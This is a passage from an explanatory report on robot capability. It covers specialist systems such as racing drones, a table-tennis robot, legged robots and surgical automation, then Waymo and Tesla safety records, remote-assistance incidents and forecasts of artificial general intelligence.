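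Simple hardware changes can also matter more than the backbone. When the main camera moved, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7% of attempts, compared with 16.8% for a version without one. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so its view doesn't depend on where the main camera is.

Trained policies have since become much more robust on this benchmark. In a comparison that ERVLA's developers published, π0 succeeded in 53.6% of attempts across all the changes, π0.5 in 85.5% and ERVLA in 86.9%. With a changed starting position, π0 succeeded in 6.0% of attempts and π0.5 in 75.5%. Black and colleagues built π0.5 on π0 and describe the broader mix of training data as their main addition, so most of π0.5's improvement over π0 probably didn't come from a stronger general model. These figures come from simulation. On the real robot, π0.5's success rate fell from 97% to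 45% when there were distracting objects on the table.

Broad robot training may not be the only way to make a policy robust either. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a *world action model*, a policy that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. Its developers trained it on the benchmark's official demonstrations, without large-scale robot pretraining, and reported 87.8% in their own tests, 2.1 points above π0.5. It succeeded in 96.2% of attempts when the starting position changed. It did less well when the camera moved or the objects were arranged very differently, cases that its developers think require reasoning about the whole scene.

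## Machines trained for one physical skill

Most of the trained policies discussed so far contain a general model, so they can't show how well a robot can move without one. Engineers have also built robots that race, play table tennis or walk over rough ground with no general model in control, and some of these robots have beaten human experts.

### Swift, the racing drone

In drone racing, pilots steer small four-propeller aircraft through gates while wearing headsets that show the view from the drone's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flies a course by itself. The course had seven square gates in a space 30 metres by 30 metres and 8 metres high, and a race was three 75-metre laps.

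Swift carries a camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Its software estimates the drone's position from both, but at high speed the estimate drifts. To correct it, a neural network finds the corners of the gates in the camera images, and the software compares them with a map of the course.

The policy receives 31 numbers. Fifteen describe the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 give the positions of the next gate's corners, and four repeat the last command. It returns the total thrust and three rates of rotation, which a conventional controller turns into motor commands. The policy has two layers of 128 nodes, or about 21,000 adjustable weights. The smallest model in the *VLM4VLA* comparison has about 80,000 times as many weights.

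Swift learned to fly by *reinforcement learning*, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. At each step,

reward = progress towards the next gate + keeping the gate in view + smoothness of the commands − penalty for a crash.

Progress is how much closer the drone has moved to the gate since the previous step. A hundred simulated drones practised in parallel for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

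A policy trained only in simulation flies badly in reality, because a simulator never quite matches the real air, motors and sensors. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore flew the policy around the real course three times, for about 50 seconds in all, while motion-capture cameras in the hall recorded the drone's true position. The recordings revealed two kinds of error. The onboard position estimate was wrong in a largely random way, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that could generate similar errors in the simulator. The drone's acceleration differed from the simulated one in a mostly predictable way, so they corrected it directly:

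acceleration = physics model + average error at the five most similar recorded moments.

Swift then practised for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. The researchers compared this method with three alternatives in simulations with realistic sensor errors or aerodynamics, and none of the alternatives completed a lap. The alternatives improved when the researchers gave them the same data on sensor errors, but only Swift's method completed the course reliably.

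Three human champions practised on the course for a week and then raced Swift. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. If Swift were only as good as its opponents, it would still win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five, so the wins alone don't prove that it was better. The times are stronger evidence, because Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one, and its laps were faster on average and more consistent.

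Some of Swift's advantage had little to do with flying skill. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots averaged 220. At 20 metres a second, a drone flies 0.8 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.4 metres in 220. Swift also had inertial data, while the pilots sat on the ground and couldn't feel the drone accelerate. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

Swift lost four races by hitting a gate, four by colliding with the other drone, and only two by being slower. Its inputs included nothing about an opponent, so it flew just as aggressively when it had a safe lead, while the human pilots could slow down to avoid a crash. The pilots could also keep racing after a crash if their drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do. Swift was also unreliable if the lighting changed enough to make the course look different from its training images.

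### Later races

Swift depended on motion-capture equipment to correct its simulator, and few places outside a laboratory have it. Racing without it was harder for machines at first. The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) outperformed professional pilots in an arena with motion capture, but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without it.

In April 2025 a competition in Abu Dhabi banned external tracking and limited the autonomous drones to a single camera and inertial sensors. The winner, a team from Delft University of Technology, also beat three human champions in a knockout tournament. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports a best time of 16.56 seconds for two laps through 11 gates and a top speed of about 100 kilometres an hour. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), by another team that finished on the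 podium in several events, reports a top speed of 43 kilometres an hour in the same time trial. The victories over people were less clear-cut, because the official results give no finishing time for any of the three pilots in their heats against the Delft drone, or for the drone in the final.

The Delft policy is even simpler than Swift's, with three layers of 64 nodes. It runs on a small chip in the drone and controls the motors directly, 500 times a second. The team also prepared it for reality differently, by randomly varying properties such as drag and motor strength during training so that the real drone would be just one more variation. For most of its policies, the team varied these properties by 40 to 50% or more.

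The system could handle some sensor problems. The drone completed the course on one flight even though electrical interference corrupted half its images. When violent turns exceeded the accelerometer's range, the software could substitute the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone. But flying faster made the drone less reliable. The slowest of the team's policies succeeded in 88.4% of its 43 flights, while the one that won the time trial completed five of seven.

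Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that people can fly a drone through gates of a new shape without practice, whereas their vision system relies on the gates being rectangular. Their drone also cannot detect other aircraft. In a race between four autonomous drones, it started first, caught up with a slower drone and flew into it.

The drone needed no general capability partly because its engineers had done most of the situational reasoning before the start. They had specified what a gate looks like, where each one stands and the order in which to pass them. Between flights, they also recalibrated the camera and chose how much risk the next policy should take.

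### A table-tennis professional

Unlike a fixed racecourse, a table-tennis opponent tries to be unpredictable. Ace, a robot arm built by Sony's AI division, must respond to shots it has never seen, often within a quarter of a second, which is far too little time for a model like GPT-6 Astra.

Ace tracks the ball with nine cameras placed outside the robot and measures its spin with three more systems that use moving mirrors. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation controls the robot during rallies. By 2026 the policy had about 4.5 million weights, which made it much larger than Swift's but still tiny for a neural network. It can aim left, right or at the middle with any of three kinds of spin, and it varies these nine skills during a match to be less predictable.

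In April 2025 the table tennis robot Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who were serious competitors with more than ten years' experience. It lost both matches against professionals, though it won one game (Walia, 2026, *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*). *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (Sony AI, 2026) reports that Ace won at least one match against seven of eight professionals between February and April 2026. The professionals included Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic team silver medallist. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) gives the count as eight of nine, probably because one player appears twice in the list of sessions.

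Winning at least one match is a generous standard. Ace won 75% or more of its matches in every session against the four women. It beat one of the four men in every match, another in half, another in a third and the last in none. Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires. All eight players were facing Ace for the first time, while Ace had trained on shots from earlier matches with professionals. A professional who had practised against it for a month might find weaknesses that players miss in a first match. Hirano guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

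Ace improved over the previous year partly because of a larger network and better simulation of the ball. The engineers also gave it stronger motors and took more than 4 kilograms off its base. Mukai and colleagues say that no industrial robot on sale is fast enough to compete with professionals, so a better policy would not have been enough without a faster arm. Sony designed its own, which can swing the racket at 22 metres a second.

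Sony AI (2026) also reports that Ace reacted quickly to balls that clipped the net, which are rare and hard to simulate. This is real but limited improvisation. The ball follows an unusual path, but Ace's task is still to return it, and the rules guarantee that nothing else will land on the table and need a different response.

Table tennis is much harder for a robot with a general-purpose body. The humanoid in *HITTER* (2025) used a planner to direct a trained controller. It could rally with a person or another humanoid but couldn't serve. *HITTER* leaves play against skilled opponents for future work.

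### Walking over rough ground

Legged robots are the best evidence that narrow training can make a robot robust outside a fixed course. In *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal on simulated hills, steps and uneven ground. The controller used no camera and relied only on measurements of the robot's joints and body motion. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water, none of which the simulation had included.

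Two years later, Miki, Lee and colleagues added sensors that let the robot see the terrain ahead. These sensors can be misleading, because tall grass looks like solid ground and the depth of snow isn't visible from above. The new controller learned when to use them and when to rely on what the robot sensed through its legs. ANYmal completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people.

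This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that only a general intelligence can cope with many rare, unfamiliar conditions. Walking may be well suited to narrow training, though. There are many kinds of ground, but they differ in only a few ways that affect walking, such as height, slope, slipperiness and how far they give way. A simulator can vary each of these widely, so a new surface is often a new combination of familiar properties. Household objects differ in many more ways that affect how to handle them, and the right movement also depends on what someone wants done with them.

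The walking controller also makes fewer decisions than a hiker. It receives a direction and a speed and keeps the robot upright while following them. A person or another program decides whether to cross a swollen stream.

### One step of an operation

Surgery requires precise handling of soft tissue, which is difficult to simulate, so researchers often train surgical robots on human demonstrations instead. In *SRT-H* (2025), published in *Science Robotics*, Kim, Chen and colleagues automated one part of a gallbladder removal. The robot had to place clips on the duct and the artery and cut between the clips, a sequence of 17 tasks.

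SRT-H has two trained policies. The upper one takes in camera images and produces a short instruction in words, such as which clip to place next. The lower one turns that instruction into instrument movements. If the lower policy makes a mistake, the upper one can issue a correction, such as to move an arm further to one side, before the task continues.

The robot completed the procedure on all eight pig gallbladders without human help. Eight successes are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 69%. The organs had been removed from the animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing as a living patient's would. Even so, the organs differed in shape, and completing 17 delicate tasks in a row is well beyond what most general models can do with a robot arm.

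A gallbladder operation has many other parts, and a surgeon has to recognise when the anatomy is abnormal or the plan should change. Most research in 2026 was still on individual steps. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), for example, tests several trained policies on following a suture while a human surgeon operates, and concludes that this kind of assistance is feasible.

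### Kung fu on television

The most widely seen display of robotic skill in 2026 was on China's Spring Festival Gala, the televised New Year's show, on 16 February. Humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree performed a martial-arts routine in which they wielded weapons, vaulted over tables and did backflips off a wall. Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) contrasted this with their stiff dancing the year before. Unitree called the routine the world's first fully autonomous performance of its kind and claimed aerial flips about 3 metres high, according to Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves during Lunar New Year*.

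"Autonomous" here means that nobody steers the robot, and an autonomous robot can still follow a script. Developers commonly teach such routines by recording or designing a sequence of poses, then rewarding a simulated robot for staying close to it:

error at time t = difference between the robot's pose and the scripted pose for time t.

The controller still has to absorb each landing and correct small errors in balance, which humanoids did poorly until recently. But the script determines what the robot should do at every moment. A robot clearing a table has no such script, because the right movement depends on where the plates are, whether anyone is still eating and what happened to the last glass it handled. Dao Insights' *Humanoid robots lead the show at China's Spring Festival Gala* describes the routines as tightly controlled and rehearsed, and "miles away" from the unpredictability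 of a home or factory.

Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts, and that its makers may have edited it or arranged the scene to avoid what the robot can't do. A live broadcast makes it harder to hide failures by editing, but the performers can still arrange the whole stage in advance. Viewers also see only one attempt and don't learn how often the robots fell in rehearsal.

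These shows persuade people because a person who can do a backflip off a wall can surely carry a tray across a room. Brooks points out that we usually judge a person's wider competence from one performance, and that this habit fails with AI programs, whose competence can be far narrower than any person's. In August 2026, half a year after the gala, The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* still listed untangling cables and chopping vegetables among the simple tasks that AI-powered robots struggle with.

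### Whether separate skills add up

Swift, the Delft drone and Ace reached expert level without general capability, so expert movement in a fixed task does not require it. The separate-bottlenecks and division-of-labour hypotheses both predict this. The carry-over hypothesis is also consistent with it if general models eventually catch up, but so far none has come close in these sports.

It doesn't follow that engineers could make a reliable household robot by collecting enough skills of this kind. Each skill works only from certain starting positions, and the previous skill has to leave the robot and the objects in one of them. A robot with 50 skills has 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible transitions from one skill to a different one, and training each skill separately tests none of these. Suppose that every skill succeeds 95% of the time and that every transition works 90% of the time. A chore that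 uses five skills would then succeed in

0.95⁵ × 0.90⁴ ≈ 51% of attempts,

although each skill looks reliable on its own. The robot also has to choose the right skill, and to recognise when it has none that fits. Swift could not have avoided its opponents by learning to play table tennis as well.

The usual reply is that a planner can choose and connect the skills, and there is good evidence for this in limited settings. In *ANYmal parkour* (2024), Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues trained separate policies for walking, jumping, climbing and crouching, then trained another policy to select among them. The robot crossed obstacle courses at up to 2 metres a second. SRT-H's upper policy does a similar job in surgery. It can also correct a bad position before the next step begins, which addresses the problem of transitions. *SurgicAI* (2024) also divides simulated suturing among specialised modules.

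None of these planners is a general model. The designers knew which skills the task would need, and the planner learned to choose among them. So even combining skills doesn't require general capability when the setting is narrow enough.

There is much less evidence for open settings. HomeBody worked in an unfamiliar kitchen, but on only two published tasks. In Anthropic's tests, the language models that supervised a trained arm policy made it worse at tasks it had already learned.

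Alternatively, a single policy trained on enough different skills might learn to recombine them without a separate planner. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports early signs of this in Physical Intelligence's π0.7. The policy nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not been trained on. The same article describes today's most advanced systems as highly likely to fail on anything outside their training data. Jonathan Hurst of the humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics calls it fundamentally flawed to assume that more data is the answer.

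## Driverless cars and situations nobody planned for

City traffic is the largest test so far of whether a machine trained for one task can cope with an open world. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, wrote on Twitter in July 2021 that generalised self-driving is hard because it "requires solving a large part of real-world AI", and that "nothing has more degrees of freedom than reality". This is the long-tail argument applied to roads. Musk didn't claim that a car must be able to prove theorems, but if he was right, a system that knows only how to drive should often get into trouble without a human driver.

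Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs such a system on a large scale. In October 2026 it had about 4,000 cars in 15 cities and completed more than half a million paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*. In California alone, it gave 1.53 million driverless rides in September, according to the regulator's data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

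The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, and compare what these detect with a detailed map the company made beforehand. Trained models identify the people and vehicles nearby, predict where each will go, and choose a path. The cars are "Level 4" on the industry's scale, which means they drive without supervision, but only in particular areas and conditions. If the software can't select an action, the car can stop and send a request for help to an employee at a remote centre.

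### The crash record

Crashes per mile are hard to compare between driverless cars and human drivers because the two groups report crashes differently. For years, federal rules required operators of driverless cars to report any contact, however slight. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile an hour. Human drivers leave around half of their crashes unreported.

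*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) focuses on outcomes that are recorded fairly well for both Waymo's cars and human drivers, such as injuries. The human crash rates came from police records in the same cities. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The study was peer reviewed, but Waymo employees wrote it.

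The company has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. An average American driver would need about 20,000 years to cover that distance. On these figures, the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than people would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. The injury crashes differ greatly by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
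|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used another method in *Rise of the machines*, an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 76% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

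One of several weaknesses in these comparisons is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims in which Waymo, over 25.3 million miles, had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the study didn't isolate sober, attentive drivers.

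Empty cars are a less obvious problem. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, but 44% of those in which the driverless car had an occupant. If Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 per million miles rose in the same proportion, it would be 1.04. The human rate of 3.77 also includes an upward correction, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction it would be about 2.56. Then

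reduction = 1 − 1.04 / 2.56 ≈ 59%.

This is a crude calculation, since Jang's sample covers several operators and earlier years, but the advantage survives both unfavourable adjustments.

The figures are weak evidence about deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles would produce only about three at the average human rate. The benchmarks also leave out freeways, and none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

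Jang mainly asked whether driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Answering this doesn't require mileage data, so the comparison can include every operator. A language model sorted the operators' written reports by crash type, and Jang compared the resulting mix with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit the driverless car about eight times as often as it hit them.

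Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, which suggests that the cars don't brake oddly and invite people to hit them. The cars seem to be good at the physical part of driving, and most of that skill had little to do with a general model.

### What the remote staff do

A car that asks for help sends a remote employee live and recorded camera views and a three-dimensional map of what its sensors detect, according to the news site TechYes. The employee answers a question or gives advice. Waymo says these agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only an American response team can move a stopped car, which it does at 2 miles an hour.

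Waymo disclosed in February 2026 that about 70 agents were on duty at any time to assist its fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, far too few to be secretly driving them. It would be more informative to know how often the cars send requests for help, but Waymo, Tesla and five other companies all refused to say when Senator Markey's office asked.

The staffing figures set only a loose limit. Seventy people around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was giving over 400,000 rides a week, so

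staff time per ride ≤ 11,760 × 60 / 400,000 ≈ 1.8 minutes.

Waymo says these exchanges typically last only seconds, so the limit is consistent with either one question in every hundred rides or several in every ride.

Remote staff can't prevent most collisions, however. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an American centre, or 250 if the centre is abroad, and then someone has to understand the scene. A car going 30 miles an hour covers 13 metres every second, so if a child runs into the road, it has to react on its own. The crash record is therefore mainly evidence of how well the car drives without help, though remote staff may contribute a good deal to its ability to get out of puzzling situations.

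### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights on major roads. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars sent staff a request for confirmation before crossing, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars froze in the middle of rides and some robotaxis blocked others.

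A person who had passed two dark intersections would have inferred that the whole neighbourhood had lost power and would not have needed to ask at the third. The cars had the right rule for each intersection but lacked the wider understanding of the situation that would have made it safe to apply the rule without checking.

The backlog also exposes an assumption in the case for remote help. If unusual events happen to different cars at different times, a small staff can deal with them. A power cut happens to all the cars in an area at once. Suppose that 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they can answer 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars each reach a dark signal every minute and ask at one in ten, the staff receive 100 requests a minute and keep up. If the cars ask at one in five, the staff receive 200 a minute. After ten minutes 600 cars' requests are waiting, and a new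 one takes over four minutes to reach the front. (The request rates are invented, but the sudden change from no queue to a long one is typical of such systems.)

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The company later paused service, had cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

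Waymo then changed the software so that cars receive information about regional outages and cross dark signals more decisively. It also revised its emergency plans. These changes address power outages, but Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the fleet can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could darken signals, block streets and also knock out the phone network the cars would need to ask for help.

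### School buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. They might slow or stop and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by late November and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

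Waymo traced the behaviour to a software fault, released an update in November, and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The recall was carried out as a software update. The violations continued, and by mid-January the Austin total was 24 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). One can't tell from these totals how much the update helped without knowing how many buses the cars met. Waymo believed that its cars now did better than human drivers.

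The best-documented case happened on 12 January 2026, after the recall. In NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal investigator, gives this preliminary sequence:

1. An empty Waymo car approached a bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. It was the first vehicle to stop.
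2. Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane next to it.
3. The car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth human driver passed the bus.
5. An agent in Michigan answered "No", which was wrong.
6. The car drove past the bus, and the driver behind followed.

Nobody was hurt. A person who saw the lights and the children should have inferred that stopping was right, whatever the other drivers did. The car's software had tentatively reached the same conclusion, but a human's advice led it to make the wrong decision. All seven companies had assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his office noted that this case casts doubt on those assurances.

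Austin's school buses run every school day, the law is explicit, and engineers could prepare for them. The school-bus failures therefore don't show that the cars can't handle the unexpected, though they are often grouped with the power cut as evidence of this. The earlier violations look like an ordinary software fault. In the January case, the remote agent provided general intelligence but made things worse.

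### Other cases from 2026

In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked SUV and that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact. The company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

That may be true of the last second, when quick reactions matter most. But a careful driver passing a school at drop-off time, with cars double-parked and children about, might already have slowed to a crawl after inferring that a hidden child could run out. The crash illustrates how a machine can react better than a person and still not anticipate as well. Federal investigators are looking into it.

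Waymo also suspended its service in Atlanta when floods "stumped" its robotaxis, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). A person can often judge the depth of water from a kerb or the wheels of a parked car, though people also drive into floods and drown. The company's staff dealt with the problem by taking the cars off the road.

### Tesla's cars

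Tesla relies on cameras, without lidar, and a large neural network that learns to turn images into driving actions. The idea is that a system with enough driving data will work anywhere, even in places the company has not mapped. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a review of this approach, cites Tesla's own figures of about 5.1 million miles per major collision on non-highway roads with its supervised system engaged, compared with 0.7 million for American drivers in general.

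The sevenfold difference doesn't show how safely these cars would drive alone, because a person sits behind the wheel and is supposed to intervene. Whenever that driver prevents a crash, the miles count towards the system's good record. The figures also compare Teslas around the world with all American vehicles, many of them older. Waymo's record is much better evidence of how safely a car can drive itself, because nobody in the car could take over.

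After the San Francisco power cut, Musk posted that it had not affected Tesla's robotaxis. Those cars had human drivers on board, so the power cut did not test them in the same way as driverless cars.

Tesla operates some cars with no one at the wheel, and its remote staff have more control than Waymo's. TechYes reported that Tesla told Senator Markey its remote staff occasionally drive a car themselves, at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a compromising position.

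### General models inside the car

Developers are now adding general models to driving systems, mostly to handle rare events. In 2024 Waymo's researchers presented EMMA, a version of Google's Gemini that takes in camera images and writes the car's future path as text. Having the model reason step by step before it wrote the path improved its planning by 6.7%. But EMMA was slow, could process only a few images at a time, and didn't use lidar.

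Waymo described a more practical arrangement in December 2025. One part of its system combines sensor data and reacts quickly. A slower vision-language model, trained with the help of Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is burning ahead, the model can recognise that the car should take another route even if there is room to pass. Both parts influence the car's path.

Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) writes a short explanation of what is happening on the road before it plans a path. Its developers reported that it planned up to 12% better in difficult cases than a version that produced only the path. This resembles the finding that robot arms do better when a policy first describes its next movement. However, the gains for both EMMA and Alpamayo-R1 come from recorded or simulated driving, so they don't measure how many stalled cars or illegal manoeuvres such a model would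 prevent on the street.

These designs are close to what the division-of-labour hypothesis suggests. They also make Waymo a less clear example of what a narrow system can do, because outsiders can't tell how much its recent performance depends on Gemini's general knowledge.

### Whether human backup is enough

The crash record is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Musk's claim. Over hundreds of millions of miles, the cars must have met many situations that no engineer had listed, yet they injured people much less often than human drivers do. A system built for driving is enough to avoid collisions on mapped city streets.

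Those who think robots need general AI can reply that a car can avoid collisions without it. A car that doesn't understand a scene can usually avoid hitting anything by stopping, and a person then interprets the scene for it. On this view, the remaining errors are exactly the ones that require situational reasoning, and help from the remote centre hides how many there are.

The power cut supports this reply fairly well, and the school zone crash may too, but the school bus cases don't. These cases come from news reports and investigations, which tend to cover dramatic failures, so they can't show what most requests for help are about. Many may be about something as simple as whether a lane is closed.

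Waymo's fixes have been specific, such as a feed of information about outages. If city streets present a limited number of kinds of trouble, such fixes will gradually make the remote staff unnecessary, but if new kinds keep appearing, the cars will continue to need help at some steady rate however many miles they drive. Yearly figures for help requests per thousand miles would do much to settle the question, but the companies withhold them. Staffing could serve as a rough substitute. At the February 2026 ratio of agents to cars, the 20,000 cars Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027 would need about 465 agents on duty. If far fewer are enough, the cars will have become more independent.

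Home robots would be harder to help remotely than driverless cars. A remote agent can often help a car with a single word, but a robot that can't fold a fitted sheet needs someone to guide its hands. When the Californian company 1X began taking orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, it offered this kind of help, with employees remotely steering the robot through chores it hadn't learned.

Figure's 56% completion rate for chores in 30 unfamiliar homes gives a rough idea of how often people might have to take over. If a robot attempted two chores an hour, failed at 44% of them, and needed ten minutes of a person's help after each failure, it would use almost nine minutes of help every hour. One helper could look after at most seven robots, compared with Waymo's 43 cars per agent. The helper would often arrive too late, because a robot that has misunderstood a chore may already have put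 a wool jumper in a hot wash.

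## Forecasts for robots and physical work

Forecasters disagree by decades about when a robot will be able to do household chores without a person guiding it. They differ on how fast the technology will improve and on what counts as success. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are especially easy to misread because only some definitions of AGI include physical tasks.

### AGI with and without physical tasks

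The best-known physical definition of general AI is the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Under the rules of a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, a robot passes if it can enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen, work out which tools and ingredients it needs, and make a cup of coffee. The market asks whether a robot will do this before 2029. *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines*, from the University of Edinburgh, describes a robot that can already prepare coffee in a busy kitchen, but that task doesn't include finding its way around an unfamiliar house.

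The test isn't purely physical. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a person supplied the movements and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, supplied the instructions. Claude made three mistakes that it couldn't recover from without human help. An experienced person would have needed about seven minutes, so it made one such mistake for every 2.3 minutes of human work. If mistakes occur at a constant rate,

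chance of finishing without one = e^(−7/2.3) ≈ 5%.

This is one attempt with an old model, so the figure is very rough. But nobody can blame the failures on a gripper.

The test's difficulty also depends on its exact wording. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) cites a version in which the robot must succeed in three different homes without any mistakes. A robot that succeeded 56% of the time, as Figure's did on chores in unfamiliar homes, would succeed in all three only about 18% of the time (0.56³). To pass nine times out of ten, it would have to succeed in each home about 97% of the time.

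Other definitions leave the body out. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, rank systems by how well they do across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and treat physical ability as an optional extra. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts regularly, also excludes physical work. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it defines AGI as a commercial system that

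- outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

AGI in this sense could exist even if no robot could load a dishwasher. Yet the institute's median expert gave 2050 for it, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which is later than the forecasting site Metaculus's median of October 2032 for a "general AI system" that also has to do manual tasks.

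The two forecasts probably differ mainly because the institute's definition requires excellence in every office job, while the Metaculus definition consists of four tests. The forecasters are also different people, and the institute's date is conditional on most of its panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thought this 80% likely, so these figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

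### The gap between two Metaculus questions

Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions, only one of which includes a physical task. The difference between their forecast dates could be read as an estimate of how far robots lag behind.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The system must also answer questions about ambiguous sentences, score well on the math section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. Metaculus chose tasks that a typical college graduate would find easy.

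Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is harder. According to the copy of the rules in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it as a machine and can send images and audio as well as text. It must also do well on tests of knowledge and programming. For the physical part, it must use suitable robot hardware to assemble a detailed model car from human-readable instructions.

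The forecasts have changed considerably:

| Date of forecast | Question | Median | 25% to 75% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | General | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| July 2025 | Weakly general | May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 |
| October 2025 | General | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| March 2026 | General | September 2032 | |
| July 2026 | Weakly general | August 2028 | |
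| July 2026 | General | October 2032 | |

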